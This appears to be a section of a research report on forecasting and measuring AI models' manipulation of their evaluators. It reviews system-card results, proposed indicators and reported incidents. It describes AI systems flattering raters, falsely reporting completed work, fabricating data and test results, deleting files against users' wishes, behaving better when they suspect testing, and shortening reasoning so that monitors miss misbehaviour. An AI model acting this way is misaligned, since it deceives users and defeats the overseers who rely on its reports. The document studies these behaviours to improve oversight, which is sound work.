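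| Passage | What it predicts | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2025: Agent-1 often tells researchers what they want to hear | Attempts | Correct, but easy |
| Late 2025: In a few rigged demonstrations, it hides failures to get better ratings | Attempts | Correct, but easy |
| Late 2025: Incidents in real use are less extreme than in 2023 and 2024 | Attempts | Doubtful |
| April 2027: Agent-3 is much better at flattery and at covering up failures | Skill | Not yet due |
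| April 2027: Agent-3 is caught less often as honesty training goes on, because it is more honest or lies better | Attempts or failure of detection | Impossible to grade |

The first two predictions mostly describe behavior that researchers had already seen. Sharma and colleagues found sycophancy in five assistants in 2023, and in 2024 the booking assistant that Williams and colleagues trained falsely claimed success.

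The prediction about milder incidents could more easily have been wrong. The scenario's examples of extreme incidents are Google's Gemini telling a user to die and the threats and manipulation by Bing's Sydney chatbot. Nothing so bizarre may have happened in late 2025, but by then Adam Raine's parents had sued OpenAI over his suicide. The prediction's accuracy depends on whether an incident has to be a single shocking message or can be months of harmful conversation.

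In the scenario's April 2027 passage, Agent-3 uses statistical tricks to make weak results look impressive, and before its honesty training it sometimes invents data. People need several days to check what it does in one day. These incidents become less frequent during training, but the company can't tell whether the model has become honest or has learned to hide its lies better. The passage allows both explanations, so neither could prove it wrong. Cotra expected the same difficulty, so the ambiguity is more an accurate description of what a developer would know than a weakness of the scenario.

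Kokotajlo and colleagues describe one check that works without knowing the right answer. OpenBrain asks Agent-3 to judge the same plan twice, presenting it first as OpenBrain's work and then as a competitor's. If the verdict changes, the model was probably flattering OpenBrain. This check would miss an invented result that the model reported the same way both times.

In November 2025, AI 2027 added a note that 2027 had been its forecasters' single most likely year for artificial general intelligence, with medians somewhat later. An uneventful April 2027 would therefore be only weak evidence against their forecasts.

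### The International AI Safety Report

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and published in February 2026, summarizes the research for governments. It states that risks from manipulation "could increase sharply via training and dependence, or plateau due to real-world complications". Only a fall in risk would contradict this forecast, so it is too vague to grade. That vagueness may be reasonable in a summary of a divided field, but it gives policymakers little help in deciding which possibility to prepare for.

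The report's statements about the present are more specific:

- **Skill.** In experiments, AI systems are often at least as persuasive as people who are not experts. Four months later, Hackenburg and colleagues reported that models had also beaten experts, so this description was soon out of date.
- **Attempts.** RLHF may reward models for manipulating users. Training models to be truthful can backfire by rewarding subtler deception.
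- **Failure of detection.** Manipulation can be difficult to detect in practice. Labeling content as AI-generated has not proved effective at reducing manipulation, and people who know AI well or use it often are just as likely to be deceived.

The finding about experienced users gives developers less reason to hope that raters will learn to recognize a model's tricks. The report also says that people who interact with AI for longer and in more personal ways are more likely to find its content persuasive, which supports Steinhardt's expectation about longer conversations.

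The chapter on manipulation says only that manipulative content could help AI systems evade oversight and control in loss-of-control scenarios. Agents falsified records in the Hugging Face incident, which shows that such attempts happen but not that they work. *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, a press release carried by AAP, adds that models can alter their behavior depending on context, which complicates safety testing. That statement does not predict how fast the problem will grow.

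### Surveys of experts

In September 2026, Levy and colleagues at the safety organization FAR.AI published a survey of eight researchers. The researchers disagreed widely about which risks from AI persuasion were greatest, mainly because they disagreed about how well persuasion works in each context.

Levy and colleagues also predict that the leading models' default propensity to manipulate will be "extremely low". This fits OpenAI's finding that reasoning about graders was nearly absent in ordinary use. But Levy and colleagues report that the UK AI Security Institute built a test after the Mythos 5 incident and found a similar propensity to deceive in GPT-6 Astra. The prediction and this finding can both be true if "default" means everyday requests and excludes hard tasks where the permitted route fails. Unless the prediction specifies this, two people could grade it differently from the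 same results.

Larger surveys of AI researchers have mostly asked when AI will reach some level of ability. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports that the median date for human-level machine intelligence moved from 2061 in a survey published in 2018 to 2047 in the 2023 survey. It also describes a Forecasting Research Institute panel that questions the same experts repeatedly to see how their views change. These dates are of little use for predicting evaluator manipulation, because a model doesn't need human-level general ability to fool a rater who has ten minutes to judge its output.

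In a survey reported in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), 249 researchers in economics, decision-making and human-computer interaction predicted whether talking with a chatbot would push people's choices further apart or closer together in an experiment with 30 decision tasks. Those who continued to an optional final part predicted the effect of a sycophantic chatbot on each task, with a chance of winning a $100 gift card. These predictions could be checked against the experiment's results, but they concerned a chatbot's effect on its users' decisions, not on the ratings it receives. The survey also did not cover how the effect would change with later models.

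Good surveys on this topic are hard to run. According to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, few experts understand both a particular risk and AI development, and formal surveys of them are expensive. Some participants wanted to test whether language models could stand in for the experts. The report warns that a model's estimates reflect its training and may be biased or manipulated. This would be a particular problem here, since the model would be estimating how often language models mislead people. ForecastBench, a benchmark that compares human and AI forecasters, could help test the idea, but it doesn't yet cover the technical questions that matter most for AI risk.

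### What a gradable question would need

The question "Will AI become better at manipulating its evaluators?" is too vague to grade. *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans*, a talk published by FAR.AI, notes that influence depends on the user, the length of the interaction and the context. A forecasting question has to specify all three, along with a number and a deadline. Levy and colleagues add that surveys should say which monitors and other barriers are in place. Otherwise, one expert may assume a monitor will stop the attempt while another assumes the monitor has already failed.

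Questions like these, invented for illustration with a deadline of December 31, 2027, would meet most of the requirements:

| What it predicts | Question |
|---|---|
| Skill | Will a model limited to human message length and speed beat coached elite debaters by at least 2 points? |
| Attempts | Will the most widely used coding agent falsely report success on more than 10 percent of a published set of impossible tasks? |
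| Failure of detection | Will raters with ten minutes per program, who can run tests, accept more than half of that agent's wrong programs? |

The thresholds for skill and detection are slightly higher than the levels Hackenburg and colleagues and Wen and colleagues found. Manipulation attempts are easy to count when tasks are impossible, because every report of success is false, whether or not a rater notices.

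Forecasters also have to give exact probabilities. The Brier score, a common measure of accuracy, is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. Steinhardt's "more than 50 percent" could mean 51 percent, which would score 0.24 if the event happened, or 99 percent, which would score 0.0001.

Finally, someone has to commit to running the experiment before the forecasters answer, because nobody will learn how many wrong programs raters accept in 2027 unless a laboratory or institute pays raters to judge them.

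## Measurements that would show a trend

Showing a trend requires repeating the same measurement on several generations of models, with the same tasks, raters and instructions. Hardly anyone has done this for evaluator manipulation. Researchers have measured parts of the problem once or twice, and companies mostly compare a new model with the one before it.

### Seven indicators

Developers or outside researchers could repeat each of these measurements for every new model. The third column gives the factor each measurement mainly relates to: whether manipulation benefits the model, whether the model can do it, whether it tries, or whether anyone notices.

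| Indicator | What it measures | Factor | Who publishes it now |
|---|---|---|---|
| False positive rate at fixed rater time | Share of wrong answers that raters accept | Can do it | Academic researchers, in single studies |
| Rating gap | How much better work looks at first than after later checks | Benefits | Nobody, though companies could |
| Persuasive effect at human message length | Change of opinion when a model writes as briefly and slowly as a person | Can do it | Academic researchers with the UK AI Security Institute |
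| Rate of reasoning about graders | Share of reasoning that mentions grading or oversight | Tries | OpenAI and Apollo Research |
| Reward-seeking gap | How far choices follow what the model believes its grader wants | Tries | Academic researchers, once |
| Deception and sycophancy rates | Share of test answers that mislead or flatter | Tries | Companies, when they release a model |
| Incident counts | Cases that users notice and report | Tries, and someone notices | A London research group, once |

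The rating gap is the difference between two shares:

rating gap = share of outputs approved at once − share that later checks confirm

Suppose programmers approve 800 of 1,000 bug fixes from an assistant, and a month later 700 of the 1,000 have held up. The gap between the approval rate and the success rate is 10 points. This gap equals the wrong outputs that people accepted minus the right ones they rejected, as a share of all outputs, so the two kinds of error can cancel out. If people accept 100 bad fixes and reject 100 good ones, the gap is zero even though training has rewarded 100 bad fixes. A company should therefore publish both counts. The measure also fails for advice whose results nobody checks, and an assistant that influences how people later judge the outcome will make the gap look smaller.

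In 2026, the models tied with coached championship debaters when limited to human message length and speed. A clear lead in a later test under the same limits would show that their arguments had improved, not just their speed or volume. But raters do see long answers, so a test with these limits understates what they face. OpenAI's health benchmark grades answers against a list of criteria, and longer answers satisfy more of them just by being longer, so OpenAI adjusts the scores for length. On the version for clinicians, it deducts 1.47 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000, which lowers GPT-5.5's score from 57.2 to 51.8. Researchers who track human ratings could also publish scores with and without a length adjustment.

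The rate of reasoning about graders and the reward-seeking gap are useful together because they fail in different circumstances. The rate depends on the model writing down its thoughts, while the gap depends on the model believing the fictional documents that describe its grader. If the rate fell while the gap grew, the most likely explanation would be that the model still responded to its grader but had stopped mentioning it.

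### How many judgments a false positive rate needs

Suppose raters accept 30 percent of an older model's wrong answers, and a developer wants to find out whether the figure for its successor has risen to 35 percent. By the usual standard, a study should have an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference of that size and a 5 percent chance of a false alarm if there is none. The number of wrong answers that raters must judge for each model is

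n ≈ 7.85 × (0.30 × 0.70 + 0.35 × 0.65) ÷ 0.05² ≈ 1,370

The number 7.85 comes from the two error limits. The part in brackets is the random variation in the two rates, and 0.05 is the difference to detect. At ten minutes each, 1,370 judgments take about 230 hours. Mixing in an equal number of correct answers doubles the time.

The formula assumes independent judgments, but some raters are lenient with everything, so 40 judgments by one person contain less information than 40 by different people. The standard correction multiplies n by 1 + (m − 1) × ρ, where m is the number of judgments per rater and ρ is the correlation between two judgments by the same rater. With m = 40 and ρ = 0.05, n rises to about 4,050, and the study needs about 100 raters per model instead of 34. Having the same people judge both models without knowing which is which removes much of this problem, since a lenient rater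 is lenient with both.

Detecting a small rise between neighboring generations takes many more judged answers than detecting the larger rise that builds up over several. If the rate climbs 5 points with each generation, it reaches 45 percent after three, and about 160 judged wrong answers per model would be enough to detect the difference. The developer has to keep the old model's answers and have the new raters judge them again, because raters in 2029 may trust AI more or less than raters in 2026 did, and a comparison with the old scores would mix that change with the change in the models.

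The tasks must stay the same as well. Researchers could use only questions that every model fails, as Wen and colleagues did with two versions of one model, but over several generations of models that set would shrink to only the hardest questions. Tasks with no solution avoid this problem because no model can solve them.

### OpenAI's models in 2026

OpenAI's safety results for three successive models in 2026 worsened, improved, then worsened again. In coding tasks, OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 went beyond what the user intended more often than GPT-5.5 did. GPT-6 Astra, released in September, did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol. The next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, did worse than GPT-6 Astra, and OpenAI shelved it.

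The best numbers come from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026):

| Result | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Falsified data labels in a simulated research task (test by Apollo Research) | 36% | 0.17% |
| Attacked a planted decoy during very hard security tasks | 55.4% | 0% |
| Serious misbehavior flags on replayed coding tasks | 0.135% | 0.063% |
| Minor misbehavior flags on the same tasks | 19.46% | 13.62% |
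| Reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated on the same tasks | 2.8% | 9.6% |
| Obeyed instructions about the form of its own reasoning (traces of 750 to 1,250 tokens) | 16.1% | 60.9% |

Two further tests most closely resemble the situation of the web shop's assistant. In one, OpenAI chose coding tasks likely to provoke false reports of completed work or testing, and Sol misled the user about four times as often as Astra. In the other, the search tool was broken, and Sol failed to mention this about ten times as often as Astra. OpenAI ran both tests without the standard instructions that discourage such behavior in its products, so the ratios between the models are more informative than the rates themselves.

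The flags in the third row come from 54,218 real tasks by OpenAI staff. The company kept each conversation up to its last turn and had both models produce a new ending, with another model simulating the tools. Astra received 34 serious flags and Sol received 73, a difference that chance alone would rarely produce. A rough 95 percent interval for the reduction from Sol to Astra is 30 to 70 percent.

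But the monitor assigns flags by judging the model's written reasoning, and Astra's reasoning contains less incriminating information than Sol's. If the monitor caught 80 percent of Sol's serious misbehavior and 37 percent of Astra's, the true rates would be equal. A drop that large in the monitor's catch rate seems unlikely, because in OpenAI's tests a monitor that saw only the models' actions did better on Astra than on Sol. Some of the improvement could still come from the monitor missing more misbehavior.

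There are only press accounts of GPT-6.1 Astra. The Business Times' *OpenAI shelves release of new AI model that can evade human oversight*, a Reuters story from September 28, cites a Wall Street Journal report that the model showed more deception than its predecessor and did not always accurately disclose what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had improved on "model laziness" but fell short on staying within its authorization and on how it reported its work to users. Neither this story nor Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* gives a deception rate, so outsiders cannot tell whether it returned to Sol's level or rose only slightly from Astra's.

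Jain's description is some evidence against the claim that better models have fewer failures to cover up. A less lazy model presumably finishes more work, yet this one reported on its work less honestly. It is a single case, and OpenAI has not yet found the cause. Engadget reports that the company will keep the same base model and use reinforcement learning to reward correct behavior. If the measured rate later falls, the model could have become either more honest or better at evading the tests, as Cotra warned.

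The shelved model also illustrates a bias in any series assembled from system cards. Companies normally publish cards for models they release. If they hold back the most deceptive models, the published deception rates can fall even while training produces deceptive models more often. Holding those models back is good for users, but a researcher who wants to know what training tends to produce needs their results too.

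### Anthropic's models and an experiment on o3

Anthropic's record is clearest on evaluation awareness. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025), a talk by a researcher at Apollo Research, reports that Claude Sonnet 3.7 was the first model in which Apollo saw unprompted remarks about being tested, in perhaps 1 or 2 percent of cases. Claude Sonnet 4.5 made such remarks more often. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.5 ended training at a similar level to Sonnet 4.5, despite a different training procedure. So the rate rose and then leveled off. By the time of Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic was studying internal activity associated with graders, and those results can't be added to a series that counts remarks.

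A model's remarks about being tested matter because they accompany better behavior. When Anthropic suppressed internal features of Sonnet 4.5 linked to fake or suspicious content, the model talked less about tests and misbehaved more. Some of its good behavior during testing probably depended on suspecting that it was being tested.

A similar doubt applies to one of the largest recorded falls in deception. Futurism's *Coming Out of Alignment* describes how OpenAI and Apollo taught o3 and o4-mini to read and reason about rules against covert action before acting, which reduced covert actions about thirtyfold. Hobbhahn says this kind of training also made the models at least twice as likely to mention evaluation. Covert actions increased when the researchers removed such remarks from the models' reasoning and decreased when they inserted them. Awareness of evaluation explained only part of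 the improvement, so the training probably did make the models more honest. This is evidence that attempts to deceive can fall sharply within one generation if a developer trains against them.

The record of sycophancy measurements is weaker. OpenAI promised in 2025 to test for sycophancy before each release, but a company can change its own test from one system card to the next. Outside benchmarks such as ELEPHANT, which gave GPT-5 the same kind of personal questions as earlier models, are better for tracking a trend, as long as someone keeps running them.

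### The fivefold rise in reported incidents

Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026), in *Scheming in the wild*, counted incidents reported on X between October 2025 and March 2026. They work at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London research group, and the UK AI Security Institute partly funded the study. They collected about 3.4 million posts that mentioned AI, expressed alarm or suspicion, and contained an image or a link to a chat. A cheap language model discarded clearly irrelevant posts. Claude Opus 4.6 scored the remaining 183,420 from 0 to 9 on the strength of the evidence, and the researchers merged posts about the same event. They counted every incident that scored 5 or more.

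| Measure | First month | Last month | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents | 65 | 319 | 4.9× |
| Posts that passed the first filter | 31,159 | 53,449 | 1.7× |
| Posts with a negative reaction to AI | 151,683 | 192,479 | 1.3× |

In one case, which closely resembles the web shop, a coding agent repeatedly claimed to have fixed a dashboard bug, then made up data so that the fix would seem to work. It explained that it did this "so you'd stop being angry". In another case, an agent invented test results for a trading strategy it had never run.

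Most of the 698 incidents are less relevant, because the count covers "scheming-related" behavior, which includes any action against the user's wishes, such as openly deleting files, even if the system hid nothing. About three quarters of the incidents scored exactly 5, a level that allows for partial evidence, minor behavior or doubts about credibility. In an opinion column, Bordoloi complains that the study makes its case through its language instead of its data. That is fair about the word "scheming", especially in headlines, but less fair about the count, since the same model scored every post by the same rules. On 52 test posts, its scores agreed with those of human reviewers slightly better than the reviewers agreed with each other.

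Growth in use is the larger problem. Shaffer Shane and colleagues found that incidents grew about three times as much as the posts that passed their filter, but that comparison adjusts for the amount of discussion, not for use. Incidents grew by roughly 49 percent a month between the two months compared, which are about four months apart. If people's use of AI agents grew at that pace, the rate of incidents per session did not change. If use tripled over the whole period, the rate rose about 1.6 times, and if it grew eightfold, the rate fell by almost 40 percent. Several powerful agents appeared during those months, along with OpenClaw, free software that lets a model act on someone's computer. Opportunities for incidents per user grew too, because an agent with access to email can delete hundreds of messages against orders, which a chatbot cannot do.

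The researchers acknowledge that they cannot separate a greater tendency of AI systems to misbehave from wider use or changes in what people report. Only AI companies know how many sessions take place. A company could publish incidents per million agent sessions, broken down by task length, without revealing anything about individual customers.

Counts of this kind also exclude any deception that users don't notice, so a model that deceived users equally often but more skillfully would produce fewer posts. A company could estimate the share that users miss by giving a sample of them reports with planted errors, telling them afterwards, and recording how many errors they had caught. If users caught 40 percent of the planted errors one year and 20 percent the next, an unchanged number of posted incidents would mean that the true number had doubled.

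### What breaks a series

Companies change their tests for good reasons. OpenAI retired two tests of resistance to malicious instructions because recent models scored near the maximum, and it expanded the categories of misbehavior that its monitor tracks from 6 to 11. In the Astra card, OpenAI warns that readers should not generally compare its figures with those in earlier cards. Within three weeks of publishing the card, it updated some of its alignment tests, then added Astra's results on the new versions. This is the right way to repair a break in a series of results, because testing the same model on both versions gives later researchers at least one point at which to join the old series to the new one. For example, they would know that a model that scored 10 percent on the old test scored 20 percent on the new one.

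A small change in a test's wording can make results as hard to compare over time as switching to a new test. The UK AI Security Institute gave Astra difficult simulated security tasks in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. When the instructions said nothing about the internet, Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 attempts (12 percent). When the instructions more explicitly ruled out internet access, it did so in 2 of 500 (0.4 percent). A researcher who saw only the two rates could easily mistake the effect of the wording for a thirtyfold improvement in the model.

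Evaluation awareness makes results harder to interpret even when the test is identical. In Apollo's tests, Astra mentioned being evaluated in 41.1 percent of samples, compared with 27.7 percent for GPT-5.5 at the same reasoning effort. Apollo concluded that, given this awareness and its short testing period, Astra's low rates of misbehavior were not substantial evidence about its alignment either way. Hobbhahn had already asked how far the other 80 percent of answers can be trusted when 20 percent mention a test. OpenAI tried to answer a similar question by excluding tasks where either model's reasoning mentioned a test, and Astra still received about 57 percent fewer serious flags than Sol. This exclusion only addresses awareness that the models state in their reasoning.

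Models differ between generations in how much of their reasoning they put into words. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that Apollo found far fewer remarks about testing in Sol than in GPT-5.5. This could mean that Sol was worse at recognizing tests, or that it recognized them without saying so. The Astra card says that Apollo could not read Sol's reasoning, so it is unclear what Apollo's earlier comparison relied on. Astra writes shorter reasoning than Sol and sometimes shortens it further when told about a monitor. Researchers can no longer treat a low count of incriminating remarks from such a model as a low rate of misbehavior. Counting actions is safer, for example by using logs to find cases where nobody ran the tests.

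Finally, companies largely test their own models. OpenAI used its own GPT-5.4 Thinking to look for reasoning about graders in Astra, and an older model from the same company may share some of the newer one's blind spots. Companies also set limits on outside testers. Apollo had three days with Astra, and METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement that gave OpenAI's communications and legal staff approval over the published post. METR still reported that Sol had cheated more than any other public model it had tested. Tracking a trend requires the outside tester to return for every model, including the disappointing ones, so a company that can decline a test can end the series of measurements.

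### Persuasion in safety frameworks

Companies are more likely to repeat a measurement if their own safety rules require it. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, which set out when dangerous capabilities require extra safeguards, listed persuasion alongside cyberattacks and biological weapons. In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the list and said it would address the risk through its usage policies, its rules for model behavior, limits on political campaigning and investigations of misuse.

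Google DeepMind, by contrast, added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025. The framework's threshold is a model that someone could misuse to systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in high-stakes settings, with severe harm as a likely result. Akbulut and colleagues describe the methods behind the company's published manipulation results for Gemini 3 Pro and have released their test materials, so other laboratories could run the same experiments on their own models. Anthropic left persuasion out of the commitments in its 2024 policy because it did not think it understood the capability well enough yet.

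| Company | Treatment of persuasion or manipulation | Likely effect on measurement |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Removed from the framework in 2025, now a matter of usage rules | No threshold that requires a repeated test |
| Google DeepMind | A capability threshold for harmful manipulation since 2025 | A reason to test each leading model |
| Anthropic | No commitment in the 2024 policy | No threshold that requires a repeated test |

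There is a case for OpenAI's decision, because the harm from political persuasion depends heavily on who uses a model and how many people they reach, and usage rules address that directly. But these rules do nothing about evaluator manipulation, where the system persuades its rater without anyone misusing it, often before any customer has seen it.

Google DeepMind's threshold would also miss most manipulation of evaluators. Raters could go from accepting 30 percent of wrong programs to 60 percent without anyone suffering severe harm that year. The European Union's AI Act has a similar limit, since it bans manipulative techniques only when they cause or are likely to cause significant harm. Akbulut and colleagues argue that testing before release should also examine the process of manipulation, because testers can observe a manipulative attempt in advance but not the harm it will do later.

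In practice, evaluator manipulation falls under alignment testing. OpenAI tests Astra for deception partly because a model that misrepresents its work interferes with people's ability to supervise it, a concern close to evaluator manipulation. Honesty about its own work was one of the standards that GPT-6.1 Astra failed, so a company can stop a release on these grounds without a persuasion threshold. The weakness is that the company decides, and outsiders learn that a model fell short without learning what the standard was.

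### Results that would count against a rising trend

Anyone who claims that the risk grows with capability should be able to name results that would change their mind. Any of these would count against the claim, and several together would be hard to explain away:

- Over three generations, raters with the same amount of time accept no larger a share of wrong answers to the same tasks, in a study big enough to detect a 5-point rise. This should hold for versions trained on human approval.
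- The rating gap shrinks on tasks of a given length, including tasks whose results take months to appear.
- Newer models still do no better than coached debaters at human message length.
- The reward-seeking gap stops growing over further reinforcement learning in several training runs, while a model deliberately trained to please its grader still shows a large gap, which would prove that the documents work.
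- Deception rates fall on tests that outsiders design and repeat, in shelved models as well as released ones, and the fall shows in the models' actions.

The false positive rate would be the most convincing of these. Researchers can take the answers from training logs, where the model was doing the work its reward depended on and had no separate test to recognize. A fall in the deception rate a company reports for its own models is weaker evidence, particularly if the models' remarks about testing also rise, as they did from Sol to Astra.

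A rise in one indicator would not by itself show that the risk is rising, because a fall in another can outweigh it. Sol misled users about four times as often as Astra in OpenAI's coding test. If that ratio held in training, fewer false reports would get through from Astra than from Sol, even if raters accepted 30 percent of Sol's and all of Astra's. This calculation depends on an accurate count of attempts, but OpenAI's count includes only the misleading reports that its own grader recognized.
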